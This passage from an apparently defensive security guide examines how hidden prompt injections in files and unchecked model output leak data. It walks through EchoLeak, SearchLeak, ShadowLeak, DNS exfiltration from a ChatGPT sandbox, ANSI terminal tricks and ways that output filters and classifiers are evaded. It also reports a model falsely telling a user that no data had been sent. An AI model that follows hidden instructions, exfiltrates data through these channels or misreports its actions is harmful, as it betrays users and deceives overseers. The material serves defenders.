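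Removing the tools doesn't protect the employee from false content. Suppose the invoice contains a hidden sentence about a five-year guarantee. The assistant includes the guarantee in its summary, and the employee approves a replacement for a three-year-old kettle. A colleague who inspected the invoice would find nothing wrong with it. Li considers the risk greatest when one person looks at the file and another acts on the model's answer.

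A hidden instruction can also spread from the original file into new documents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a demonstration by the researcher Håkon Måløy, in which Copilot used a market analysis containing a hidden instruction as a source for a quarterly report. Copilot halved every financial figure and copied the instruction into the report in white text. When Måløy used only that report as a source for the next one, Copilot halved the figures and copied the instruction again. Employees had even less reason to suspect the first report because it was an internal document.

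Microsoft responded to Måløy by blocking the original wording and later upgrading the model to GPT-5.5. Måløy reported that a modified version worked on GPT-5.6 the next day, and that he could still reproduce this kind of attack when he published it on 28 July. The attack spreads only when someone uses an affected document in a new draft. The shop could create a similar problem if employees saved the assistant's summaries in tickets, because the nightly job would copy them into the search index.

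### Comparing the extracted text with the page

A scan for hidden content compares what the model will read with what a person would see. The application extracts the text as usual, while an isolated program renders each page as an image and reads the words from it with OCR or a model that accepts images. The code then normalizes spacing, capitalization and hyphens and aligns the two texts. Words that appear only in the extracted text may be hidden, while any found only in the rendering may be missing from the prompt. Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe PhantomLint, an earlier detector for PDFs and web pages, as based on this mismatch.

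The program has to read the image itself. Some tools instead convert the document to PDF and read the PDF's text, which still contains the hidden words. In Li's test, a check of this kind missed text in half-point type.

Checking for suspicious formatting flags too many legitimate files, though it is simpler than comparing the extracted text with the visible page. Scanning software, for instance, often stores the recognised words as an invisible layer over the page image so that people can search it. A rule against invisible text would flag all of these scans. The comparison passes them because the image shows the same words.

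OCR makes mistakes, so the shop has to decide how large a difference it will tolerate. Suppose the software misreads 1% of words, independently. The chance of at least one mistake on a 200-word page is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so flagging every difference would flag most pages. If the scan flags only three or more wrong words in a row, the chance that OCR mistakes alone will get a page flagged falls to about 0.02%. Real errors cluster around stains and logos, so the true figure would be higher. This tolerance would catch a hidden sentence but miss the two letters that turn "authorized" into "unauthorized".

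For Office documents, Li avoids most of this trouble with a program called Prism. Word's file format has published rules for which text is visible, so Prism can work out the visible text from the file without rendering the page. It renders a document only when the rules don't settle something, such as the position of a floating text box. Prism can replace the extraction library, so that hidden text never reaches the model, or check the library's output and report differences.

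Li tested Prism on 28 more altered documents. Prism recovered the visible text from all of them, while an ordinary library gave the wrong text every time. With so few files, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% by the 3/n rule given earlier. The documents also used only hiding methods that Prism was built to handle.

When used as a checker, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), including 2 of 54 Word documents. Several of the flagged files did contain text that a person wouldn't see. The files came from a collection that programmers use to test an Office library, so the rate may differ for customers' invoices.

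Processing time depends on whether a page has to be rendered. Prism takes about a tenth of a millisecond per Word document when it works from the rules. Rendering and reading a document takes about 12 seconds, and roughly 21% of the Word documents in Li's sample would need this. Rendering only those would bring the average to about 2.5 seconds per document. The shop could accept these delays for attachments that employees ask about, but some customers in the public chat would notice the wait.

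Prism doesn't read PDFs, which are probably the shop's most common upload. The best figures for PDFs come from CrackedPDFs, a collection of 29,322 generated files that Thienpreecha and Subramanian built to test detectors. They hid instructions in about a third of the files, using white, tiny or invisible text and text outside the page. Many of the harmless files were matched variants of the same documents, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising side effects of how the files were made.

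Their detector is a classifier that combines the extracted words with evidence from the file's structure, such as the position and colour of each piece of text, rather than comparing two readings of the page. On documents it had not seen in training, it caught 971 of 973 files with injections and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4.0%. Its accuracy on the injected files and their 973 matched harmless variants was 95.9%, which implies that nearly all the false alarms were among the variants. That would mean it flagged about 8% of the variants and hardly any of the untouched originals.

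Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the injected files. Text extraction removes the colour and position that make a hidden sentence suspicious, so the shop should scan a file before extracting its text.

These rates may not hold outside the benchmark. All the files are synthetic and one page long, none are scans, and no attacker adapted to the detector. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left one hiding method out of the training data, the detector sometimes failed. When the first letters of lines or words spelled out the message, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing.

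When the scan flags a file, the shop can still use the file by giving the model only the words OCR reads from the rendered page and showing the employee what was removed. OCR might misread an order number, so the code should check it against the database. This method also removes alternative text, including legitimate descriptions of pictures.

The scan does not detect visible instructions. If the kettle invoice states in ordinary black type that the assistant must approve a refund, the extracted text matches the rendered page. The scan also misses a false price or a forged date for the same reason. An employee who reads the page may notice any of these, but staff often use the assistant to avoid reading it.

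## What happens when model output is passed on unchecked

Some injections will get past the checks on messages and files, so the application code has to treat every reply as text that an attacker may have written. Output handling makes that text safe for the program that receives it. The method depends on the program, because different programs treat different characters as special. For example, a browser can interpret an angle bracket as the start of a tag, while a terminal displays it as ordinary text but interprets invisible control codes as commands.

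| Receiver | What it acts on | Where the shop has one | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser displaying HTML | Tags and scripts | Chat window, staff console, log viewer | Escaping or sanitising |
| Browser loading images and links | Web addresses | Chat window, staff console | No automatic fetching, or approved hosts only |
| Database | SQL commands | Order lookup | Parameters in fixed queries |
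| Shell or code interpreter | Commands and program code | Nowhere | Avoidance, or isolation |
| Server that opens web addresses | Web addresses | Nowhere in the assistant itself | A list of approved destinations |
| Terminal | Control codes | Developers' computers | Removal of non-printing characters |

### HTML in the browser

If a reply contains a script and the page inserts the reply as HTML, the browser can run the script as part of the shop's own page. This attack is called cross-site scripting. In the public chat, the script could read the customer's conversation. In the staff console, it could use the employee's login to open other tickets or change orders.

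Escaping replaces each special character with a code that displays the same character, so "<" becomes "&amp;lt;" and the browser shows a bracket instead of starting a tag. This is right for text without formatting, such as file names, error messages and everything in the log viewer. Replies need bold type and lists, and if the shop escaped the finished HTML, customers would see the tags. Replies therefore need a sanitiser, which parses the HTML, keeps only the elements and attributes on a short list, and drops the rest.

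The shop should sanitise after it converts the Markdown. Markdown allows HTML tags, and many converters pass them through unless a developer switches this off. The converter also creates HTML. A Markdown link whose address starts with "javascript:" contains no tag, but the converter turns it into an HTML link that can run a script when someone clicks it. The sanitiser should therefore accept only ordinary web addresses in links.

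OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends encoding replies for the place where they will appear and adding a strict content security policy. A site sends this policy with each page to limit which hosts the browser may load scripts, images and other content from. The policy is a second barrier if the sanitiser misses something.

### An image that sends out an order

Data can leak even if no script runs, because an image is ordinary HTML that many sanitisers keep. Suppose an attacker emails the shop a complaint that also contains an injection, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise the ticket:

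1. The model follows the injection and makes a tool call for another customer's order. The application code runs it, since the order lookup can read every order.
2. The model writes an accurate summary followed by a Markdown image. The image's address begins with the name of the attacker's server and continues with the customer's name, street and purchases.
3. The converter turns this into an HTML image, and the sanitiser keeps it.
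4. The employee's browser requests the picture from the attacker's server, which means sending it the whole address.
5. The server records the address in its log, as web servers normally do, and returns a transparent picture one pixel wide.

The employee has clicked nothing and sees only the summary. Browsers and servers commonly accept addresses of 2,000 characters, enough for about 20 orders at 100 characters each, and a reply can contain several images, each with its own address. The shop's mistake was to pass an address written by the model to the browser without checking it.

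The safest option is to load no images from replies. The staff console can show an image's description as plain text, and a ticket summary loses little without pictures. If customers need product photos in the chat, the model can supply a product number and the application code can look up the photo's address. The model then controls only the product number and not the address, just as user input in a parameterised query controls only a value and not the query itself.

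A service that has to accept addresses from the model needs a short list of approved hosts. The code should parse the address and compare the full host name with the list. If the code only searches for "shop.example" somewhere in the address, it also accepts "shop.example.attacker.example".

Even the shop's own host can be unsafe to include in the list of allowed image hosts. If the staff console closes a ticket whenever a browser opens a certain address, an image with that address will close the ticket, because the browser sends the employee's login with the request. *Insecure Output Handling in Large Language Models* (Naik, Naik and Naik, 2026) includes such request forgery among the attacks on web applications. The shop can serve photos from a separate host and ensure that a request to load a page never changes data.

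A link leaks data only if someone clicks it, but employees have reason to trust links in their own console. Rules about image hosts don't apply to clicks, so the shop has to restrict links separately, for example to its help articles. Replies the shop emails need the same restrictions, because some mail programs also load images automatically.

### How data left through Teams and Bing

In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described earlier, one email could make the assistant send out internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack's steps from public material. Copilot's output code removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual Markdown form, with the address directly after the link text. It missed links in another Markdown form, which puts a label after the text and the address further down. The attacker used this form for an image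 as well, so the user no longer had to click.

Copilot's content security policy still blocked images from unknown hosts, but its list of approved hosts included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content for previews. The image's address pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address as a parameter. The browser contacted the Teams service, which then requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it. Microsoft had wrongly assumed that the browser would display the reply safely and that the Teams service would fetch only harmless addresses.

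A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar leak in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot for companies. The attack begins with one click on a link to Microsoft's own site. As in Reprompt, the link carries an injection. Copilot then searches the user's mail and puts the result, such as an email subject line containing a security code, into an image address.

Microsoft defended against HTML in replies by marking it as text once Copilot had finished writing. But the page displayed the reply as the model produced it, so the browser requested the image before the HTML was marked as text. The page's policy allowed images from any Bing host, and Bing's image-search feature fetches a picture from whatever address it receives, so Bing's server passed the data on to the attacker. Microsoft wrongly trusted both the browser, which received an unchecked partial reply, and Bing.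 The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, and Varonis confirms that Microsoft has fixed it.

In both attacks, the content security policy worked as designed. An approved-host list controls which server the browser contacts but not what that server does next. Claude Cowork's list had the same weakness because it allowed uploads to Anthropic's domain regardless of whose account received them.

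The shop should therefore find out whether any approved host fetches addresses on request or lets strangers store files and read access logs. Shared cloud storage often fails this test, since an attacker can rent space on it. The list should also name individual hosts, because an entry for a whole domain includes services the shop has never examined.

Varonis advises developers to sanitise replies when the page renders them. If the shop displays replies piece by piece, its script can collect the text received so far, then convert and sanitise all of it before updating the page. The sanitiser has to work on a copy that the browser doesn't load, or the browser may send the image request before the sanitiser finishes.

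Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting replies to a safe subset of formatting, namely links, emphasis and plain images. EchoLeak needed only a plain image, so this subset is safe only if the code also restricts hosts. Reddy and Gujral also include a table of which defences would stop each step of the attack. Although one passage mentions "our tests", they call the table theoretical and ran no experiments, so it is based on reasoning alone.

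One defence in the table is a signed media proxy, a server that fetches only images whose addresses carry the application's signature. This works if the application signs only addresses it chose itself. If it signed every address in the model's reply, the proxy would also fetch addresses supplied by an attacker, as Teams did.

### Database queries

The shop's order lookup uses a fixed, parameterised query, so the order number in the model's tool call can't change the command. But the query doesn't check whether the order belongs to the person asking, so it also accepts another customer's order number.

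The query therefore needs a second condition that the model can't influence. In the public chat, a form outside the conversation could ask for the postcode on the order, and the database would return the order only if both values matched. In the staff console, the code could allow only orders that an employee has linked to the open ticket.

Some services let the model write entire database queries, so that staff can ask for information such as last month's returns by town. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, but parameters protect only the values inserted into a fixed query, so they don't help when the model writes the whole query.

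*Insecure Output Handling*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, advises against running model-generated SQL directly and recommends strict query builders where possible. With a query builder, the model returns its choice of table, columns and conditions in a structured format, and conventional code checks each choice against a list of allowed options and assembles the command. Table and column names need such a list because databases don't accept them as parameters.

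A read-only database account limits the damage if a bad query gets through. It would prevent the deletion in OWASP's example, in which a user asks a chat feature to delete all the tables and the model writes the query, but it wouldn't keep anyone from reading the shop's orders. For questions about returns, the shop could give the account access only to a version of the data without names and addresses, and limit the rows and running time of each query.

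### Commands and program code

A shell runs text as operating system commands, and functions such as Python's `exec` run text as program code. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises developers never to pass model output to either automatically. If a program needs one value from the model, such as a page number for a PDF tool, the code can start the tool without a shell and pass the value as a separate argument. The code still has to check the value, because many tools treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option.

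JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) examines Vanna.AI, a Python library that answers questions about a database. Vanna had a language model write an SQL query and ran the query. It then asked the model for Python code to chart the results and passed this code to `exec`.

JFrog's researchers were looking for SQL injection when they found that they could ask Vanna for a harmless query that returned a sentence. The database ran the query correctly. Vanna then copied the query's text into its prompt for the chart, where the sentence acted as a prompt injection, and the model added the researchers' code to its own. In the demonstration, this code listed the files in a folder on the computer running Vanna, but an attacker could have run other code in the same way.

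Vanna's mistake was to run the model's chart code in the Python interpreter, so a perfect check on the SQL would not have helped. Charts were on by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565*, and Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to safer use. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), which covers a parallel report by another researcher, names the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. A sandbox would have limited the damage, but most charts don't require code from the model. The model can return a chart type and column names, and conventional code can draw the chart.

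### An exit from an isolated runtime

Other services need to run the model's code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet in a way no developer anticipated. ChatGPT runs such code in a container with no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the container could still look up domain names.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into network addresses. If the nearest DNS server, called a resolver, has no stored address for a name, the query eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run. Code in the container could put stolen data in front of the attacker's domain name and look up the result. The resolver delivered the query, with the data in it, even though the container never connected to the attacker.

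A domain name has at most 253 characters. If each character carries five bits, one lookup can carry roughly 140 bytes in addition to the attacker's domain and the dots, so a page of 3,000 characters needs about 22 lookups. The attacker's server could also put commands in its answers. The researchers used this to control the container remotely, and the results of their commands never appeared in the chat.

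The attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips, or opened a custom GPT with malicious instructions. In one demonstration, a GPT presented as a personal doctor sent out a patient's name from an uploaded PDF and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. A model's reply is poor evidence of whether data has been sent out, so an operator has to check network records instead.

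The resolver was the receiver that should not have been trusted. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem itself, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* describes whether such use occurred as unknown. The more cautious second wording fits better because victims would have seen no warning.

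As with Teams and Bing, the data left through a service that the system needed for its normal work. If the shop adds a code interpreter, it should give the container no DNS resolver, or one that resolves only a fixed list of names. It can then test the isolation from inside the container by trying to send out a harmless marked string through web requests, DNS lookups, software installers and shared storage.

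### Servers that open web addresses

An assistant with a tool for opening web addresses can leak data without a browser or a code interpreter. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox, add it to an attacker's web address, and open that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the service's side, so records from the user's browser and an employer's computers might contain no trace of it. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. OpenAI had wrongly trusted the tool that opened the address.

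Such a tool can also reach machines on the operator's internal network, which is the server-side request forgery described earlier for XML files. Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking private network addresses and long chains of redirects, and limiting the size and duration of each response. They also warn of DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's DNS server returns a harmless address when the code checks a domain name, then an internal address when the code fetches the page. The code can prevent this by connecting to the address it checked.

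These checks protect the internal network but don't stop exfiltration, since the attacker's server has an ordinary public address. To prevent exfiltration, the operator needs a list of approved destinations or a person who confirms each request. The list should exclude any destination that fetches addresses on behalf of others.

The shop's assistant has no tool for opening links, but other software may open the ones in its replies. If an employee pastes a reply into a team chat, the chat company's server may fetch every link to build a preview. The shop can prevent this by switching off previews or removing unapproved links before anyone can copy them.

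### Terminals and control codes

When a developer searches the shop's log from the command line, the terminal displays customers' messages and the model's replies. Terminals interpret ANSI escape codes, which are sequences of characters that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Each sequence normally starts with an invisible character called escape.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reports tests in which version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, which developers use in a terminal, passed ANSI codes from connected tools to the screen without filtering them. A malicious tool could use these codes to hide an instruction, either by printing it in white on a white background or by moving the cursor back and writing harmless text over it. It could also clear the screen or display a link whose visible address differed from its real destination.

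The model still received the hidden instruction and, in one example, recommended that the developer download software packages from the attacker's server. The wrongly trusted receiver was the developer's terminal. Overwriting hides the instruction on any background, while white text hides it only on a light one. The tested version is an early one, so current releases may behave differently.

The codes in these tests came from a tool. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* covers the case where an injection makes the model write them. In April 2026, MITRE added advice on model output to *CWE-150*, its catalogue entry for this weakness. The entry also describes a terminal in which one such code could trigger a DNS lookup of an attacker's domain name, which leaks information.

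Trail of Bits suggests replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder. MITRE's advice to allow only printable characters and selected white space is safer, because some attacks don't need an escape character. Embrace The Red's tests, for instance, include hiding text with the backspace character. However, MITRE gives the carriage return as an example of white space that a program might allow, and in a terminal this character alone can move the cursor to the start of the line, so that later text overwrites earlier text. Besides printable characters, the shop's log tool should therefore allow only line feeds and tabs. It should clean the text when displaying it and keep the stored log unchanged, so that someone investigating an attack can still find the codes.

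Cleaning text only for display causes trouble if a program then acts on the original. MITRE lists an application that removed the codes from the file name it displayed when asking for the user's permission but kept them in the actual name, so the user might grant access to the wrong file.

### The wider scope of OWASP's entry

OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling lists browsers, databases, shells, file paths and emails as places where unchecked output does harm. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now explicitly covers terminals and code editors that interpret ANSI codes, and programs that automatically fetch resources named in a reply.

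The 2025 entry in the list already partly covered the danger of automatic fetching. In one of its examples, a model sends stolen data to an attacker's server, but the example doesn't specify which program makes the request. Developers using that version as a checklist could have escaped the shop's HTML and parameterised its order query but left the staff console loading images from any host.

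## What output filters catch and what they miss

An output filter checks the content of a reply and blocks or edits it. Output handling doesn't check content, and neither can replace the other. Suppose a visitor persuades the shop assistant to give him another customer's address. The reply is plain text without special characters, so escaping and sanitising leave it unchanged. Only a filter that recognises the address could stop it. Suppose instead that a ticket contains an HTML tag with a script, and the assistant copies the tag into its summary for an employee. The summary contains no personal data or offensive content, so a filter lets it through. If the staff console has no sanitiser, the browser runs the script.

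Output handling follows exact rules. Most filters make an estimate, so they miss some bad replies and stop some good ones.

### Patterns, checksums and names

The simplest filters search for text with a known form, such as an email address, a postcode or an access key that starts with a fixed prefix. Card numbers also contain a check digit, which the filter can test. The filter doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total for a genuine card number is a multiple of 10. One random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of the false alarms that parcel numbers of the same length would cause.

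Names are hard to catch with patterns because they have no fixed form. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared several methods on a sample program that turns résumés into profiles. Patterns alone caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name that the program didn't already know. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a model trained to recognise names, caught everything. A lighter combination also caught everything, and took a median of 13.48 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the time the language model took. The experiment checked text going into a model, but the same tools can check replies.

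Presidio does much worse on harder text. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, it found only 7% of the most sensitive personal data, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar text Presidio found every US social security number and IP address, while a Qwen language model missed 22.3% of people's names. A filter can therefore use patterns for data with a fixed form and a trained model for the rest.

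Ordinary numbers cause many false alarms in personal-data filters. When *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on tutoring conversations, about three in four of its flags were wrong. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested OpenAI's privacy-filter model on the sample data supplied with the model. The model found 63% of the personal data, and 62% of its flags were correct. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms. The shop should expect similar trouble because its replies are full of order numbers, prices and delivery dates.

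Newer detectors do better on common types of data. The one in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) found 98.6% of card numbers and 99.9% of email addresses at a setting that flagged 0.25% of real chatbot conversations. It found 94.9% of driving licence numbers by the paper's own labels but 59.8% by the dataset's original labels, so a catch rate also depends on which text was labelled as personal data.

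Filtering is also harder for the shop because many of its replies should contain personal data. A customer who asks about a parcel may need to see the delivery address, and a filter can't determine from the text whose address it is. If the shop adds the postcode form suggested earlier, the application code can compare the names and addresses in a reply with the order the customer has confirmed and flag any that don't match.

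### Planted markers

A developer can put a random string, called a canary word, in the prompt template and block any reply that contains it. The string appears nowhere else, so a match almost certainly means that the model has repeated its instructions. But *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the canary check in a detection tool called Vigil and found that models sometimes left the word out when they repeated their instructions. Searching replies for the instructions themselves catches some of these leaks, but not those in which the model has rewritten the instructions in another form.

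The shop's prompt template contains little worth stealing, but the same idea can protect its order database. The shop can add a fictitious order with an invented customer. If the invented name appears in a lookup result or a reply, someone is probably trying order numbers one after another. False alarms would be rare because nobody has a reason to look up that order.

### Classifiers for harmful content

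A safety classifier estimates whether a reply contains material such as threats, hate speech or instructions for a crime. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells competing products, but it didn't build the filters it tested. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42 switched off the input filters and sent 123 prompts that had previously got models to break their rules. All three platforms used the same model, which refused 109 of the prompts, leaving 14 harmful replies for each output filter to catch.

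| Platform | Harmful replies caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 57% |

The filters wrongly blocked at most two of the replies to 1,000 harmless prompts. Fourteen harmful replies are too few to rank the platforms, but the test shows that an output filter can catch some harmful replies that a model's own refusals didn't prevent, and miss others.

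Many published comparisons, including Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, test classifiers only on users' prompts and not on replies. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. In *TRACE* (2026), the classifier PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones, but its F1 score on final replies was only about 30%. (F1 combines the share of harmful items found with the share of flags that are correct.) *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 82% on replies for its own classifier. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 also depends on how common harmful replies are in the test.

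In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools would have prevented real failures. They collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the company that ran it, replayed them through ten moderation systems, and found a significant gap in protection. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of the incidents. Safety classifiers have difficulty detecting it because a false claim can be polite and sound harmless. If the shop assistant promises a five-year guarantee that doesn't exist, the classifier can't detect the error without the real guarantee terms.

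### Schemas and code scanners

Schema validation checks the form of a structured reply against a schema, which lists the fields the reply may contain and the type and maximum length of each. The shop could require a tool call to contain one eight-digit order number and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar checks on the results that tools return, since an attacker can put an instruction in a field meant for a yes or no. Schema validation is exact and fast, but it doesn't check meaning. It would accept another customer's eight-digit order number, and almost any text in a free-text field.

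Services that let a model write code can scan that code for known mistakes, such as pasting a user's text into an SQL command. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeShield, a scanner that Meta uses. In a test on hand-checked code, it found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct. A first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases. The rest go to a second scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. CodeShield looks for insecure code, so it can miss secure code that does something the user never wanted, such as deleting the wrong files.

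### Where a filter sits and what it costs

The shop can run most of these filters in its application code, before passing on the model's reply. Each filter adds some delay. RealGuard's classifier takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier one that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate in *Exstill* that a specialised chip could deliver a verdict within a millisecond, but nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

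The company that runs the model can also use a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A company that rents its model can't see these numbers.

Anthropic uses a probe in a system designed to stop its models from helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless questions.

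*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) then tested three other designs. The first, an "exchange classifier", classifies the reply together with the prompt. The second checks every exchange with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The third uses a probe for that first check. People paid to break each system made hundreds of thousands of attempts.

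| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and fairly certain, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, testers would find about four vulnerabilities in it on average, but would still find one or none about one time in nine. The results also come from the system's developers and cover only weapons, so they don't show how well such a system would detect a leaked address.

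### Replies that arrive word by word

Most chat services stream replies, displaying the text as the model writes it. If the filter waits for the complete reply, the user sees an empty window until then. If the page displays the text before the filter checks it, the user may read something the filter should block, such as an address, before the page removes it.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking one completed sentence or group of sentences at a time and displaying only what has passed. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the first sentence has 25, the customer waits an extra half second plus the time for the check. Waiting for whole sentences also keeps pattern filters from missing a card number because it arrived in two pieces. A filter that doesn't wait for whole sentences has to hold back at least as much text as the longest item it looks for.

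Other systems judge every token. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops a reply when the number of tokens it classifies as harmful reaches a set limit. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to forecast from the beginning of a reply whether the rest will be harmful. Both methods suit instructions that become dangerous over several paragraphs, but are less suited to leaks, because a phone number is only a few tokens long and the customer may see all of it before the count reaches the limit. The SentGuard paper also argues that judging fragments leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms.

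### Actions that come before the reply

When a model can use tools, it may send data out before there is a reply to check. In the ShadowLeak attack described earlier, the agent sent the stolen data by opening a web address. A filter on the final reply would have run too late to stop this, so the operator has to check each tool call before the application code runs it.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured the delay from such a check on a laptop. The median delay was 67.6 milliseconds per tool call, and for 95% of calls it was at most 81.1 milliseconds. Starting the checking program and passing data to it took nearly all of that time, so a check built into the application could be much faster.

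A classifier built for harmful text may work poorly against prompt injections. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a set of prepared violations, with 9% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools, it flagged only 54%, with 10% false alarms. A request to send a file to a new address contains no offensive words, and whether it is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

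LlamaFirewall includes an experimental tool, AlignmentCheck, that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. On recorded AgentDojo runs, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. The checks were slow because a large model had to reason about each run. The shop doesn't need this kind of check if it adds the second condition suggested earlier to its database query, because the order lookup is its only tool.

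### Why most alarms are false

Most of the injection classifier's alarms in the earlier example were false, and the problem is worse for leaks if they are rarer than attacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 replies leak data, and a filter catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It catches 95 leaks, misses five, and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless replies. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

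In general, if p is the share of replies that leak, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When leaks are this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the catch rate. Even if a filter caught all 100 leaks, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. The next table keeps the catch rate at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
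|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 95 | 3.7% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

If the shop blocks every flagged reply at the 1% rate, it blocks about 105 harmless answers for each leak it stops. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Taiwan, reports from experience with live services that false alarms can badly harm the user experience and raise maintenance costs. The shop can reduce the harm by removing only the suspicious words, so that a false alarm deprives the customer of a delivery date instead of the whole answer.

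The shop is small enough for an employee to review every alarm. At 5,000 replies a day, a million replies take 200 days, so the employee would see about 50 alarms a day and could check them in less than an hour at a minute each. But only one real leak would turn up every two days, and someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. Customers in a live chat also won't wait for a review, so the employee would usually find a leak after it had happened. The review would still help the shop find and fix the gap that caused the leak.

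A second filter can reduce the number of alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are now real, but nine or ten more leaks are missed. This assumes that the two filters make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine different kinds of filter.

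### Data in another form

A filter that matches known patterns can miss the same data in a different form. The model may reword, translate or encode an address so that no pattern matches, and whoever receives the reply can recover the original. The 95% catch rate in the example above is therefore an overestimate when the attacker knows about the filter, while the number of false alarms stays the same.

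Cunningham and colleagues found that replies can be disguised so well that a classifier needs the request to interpret them. The exchange classifier takes both as input for this reason. In an indirect injection, though, the request for disguise is in a ticket or a file, so the shop would have to give the filter the whole prompt, not only the customer's message.

When an attacker makes a model disguise its output, the answers become less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that used disguised output. This loss of accuracy protects difficult technical answers more than personal data, because copying out an address in another form takes much less skill than solving a chemistry problem.

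### How much to rely on a filter

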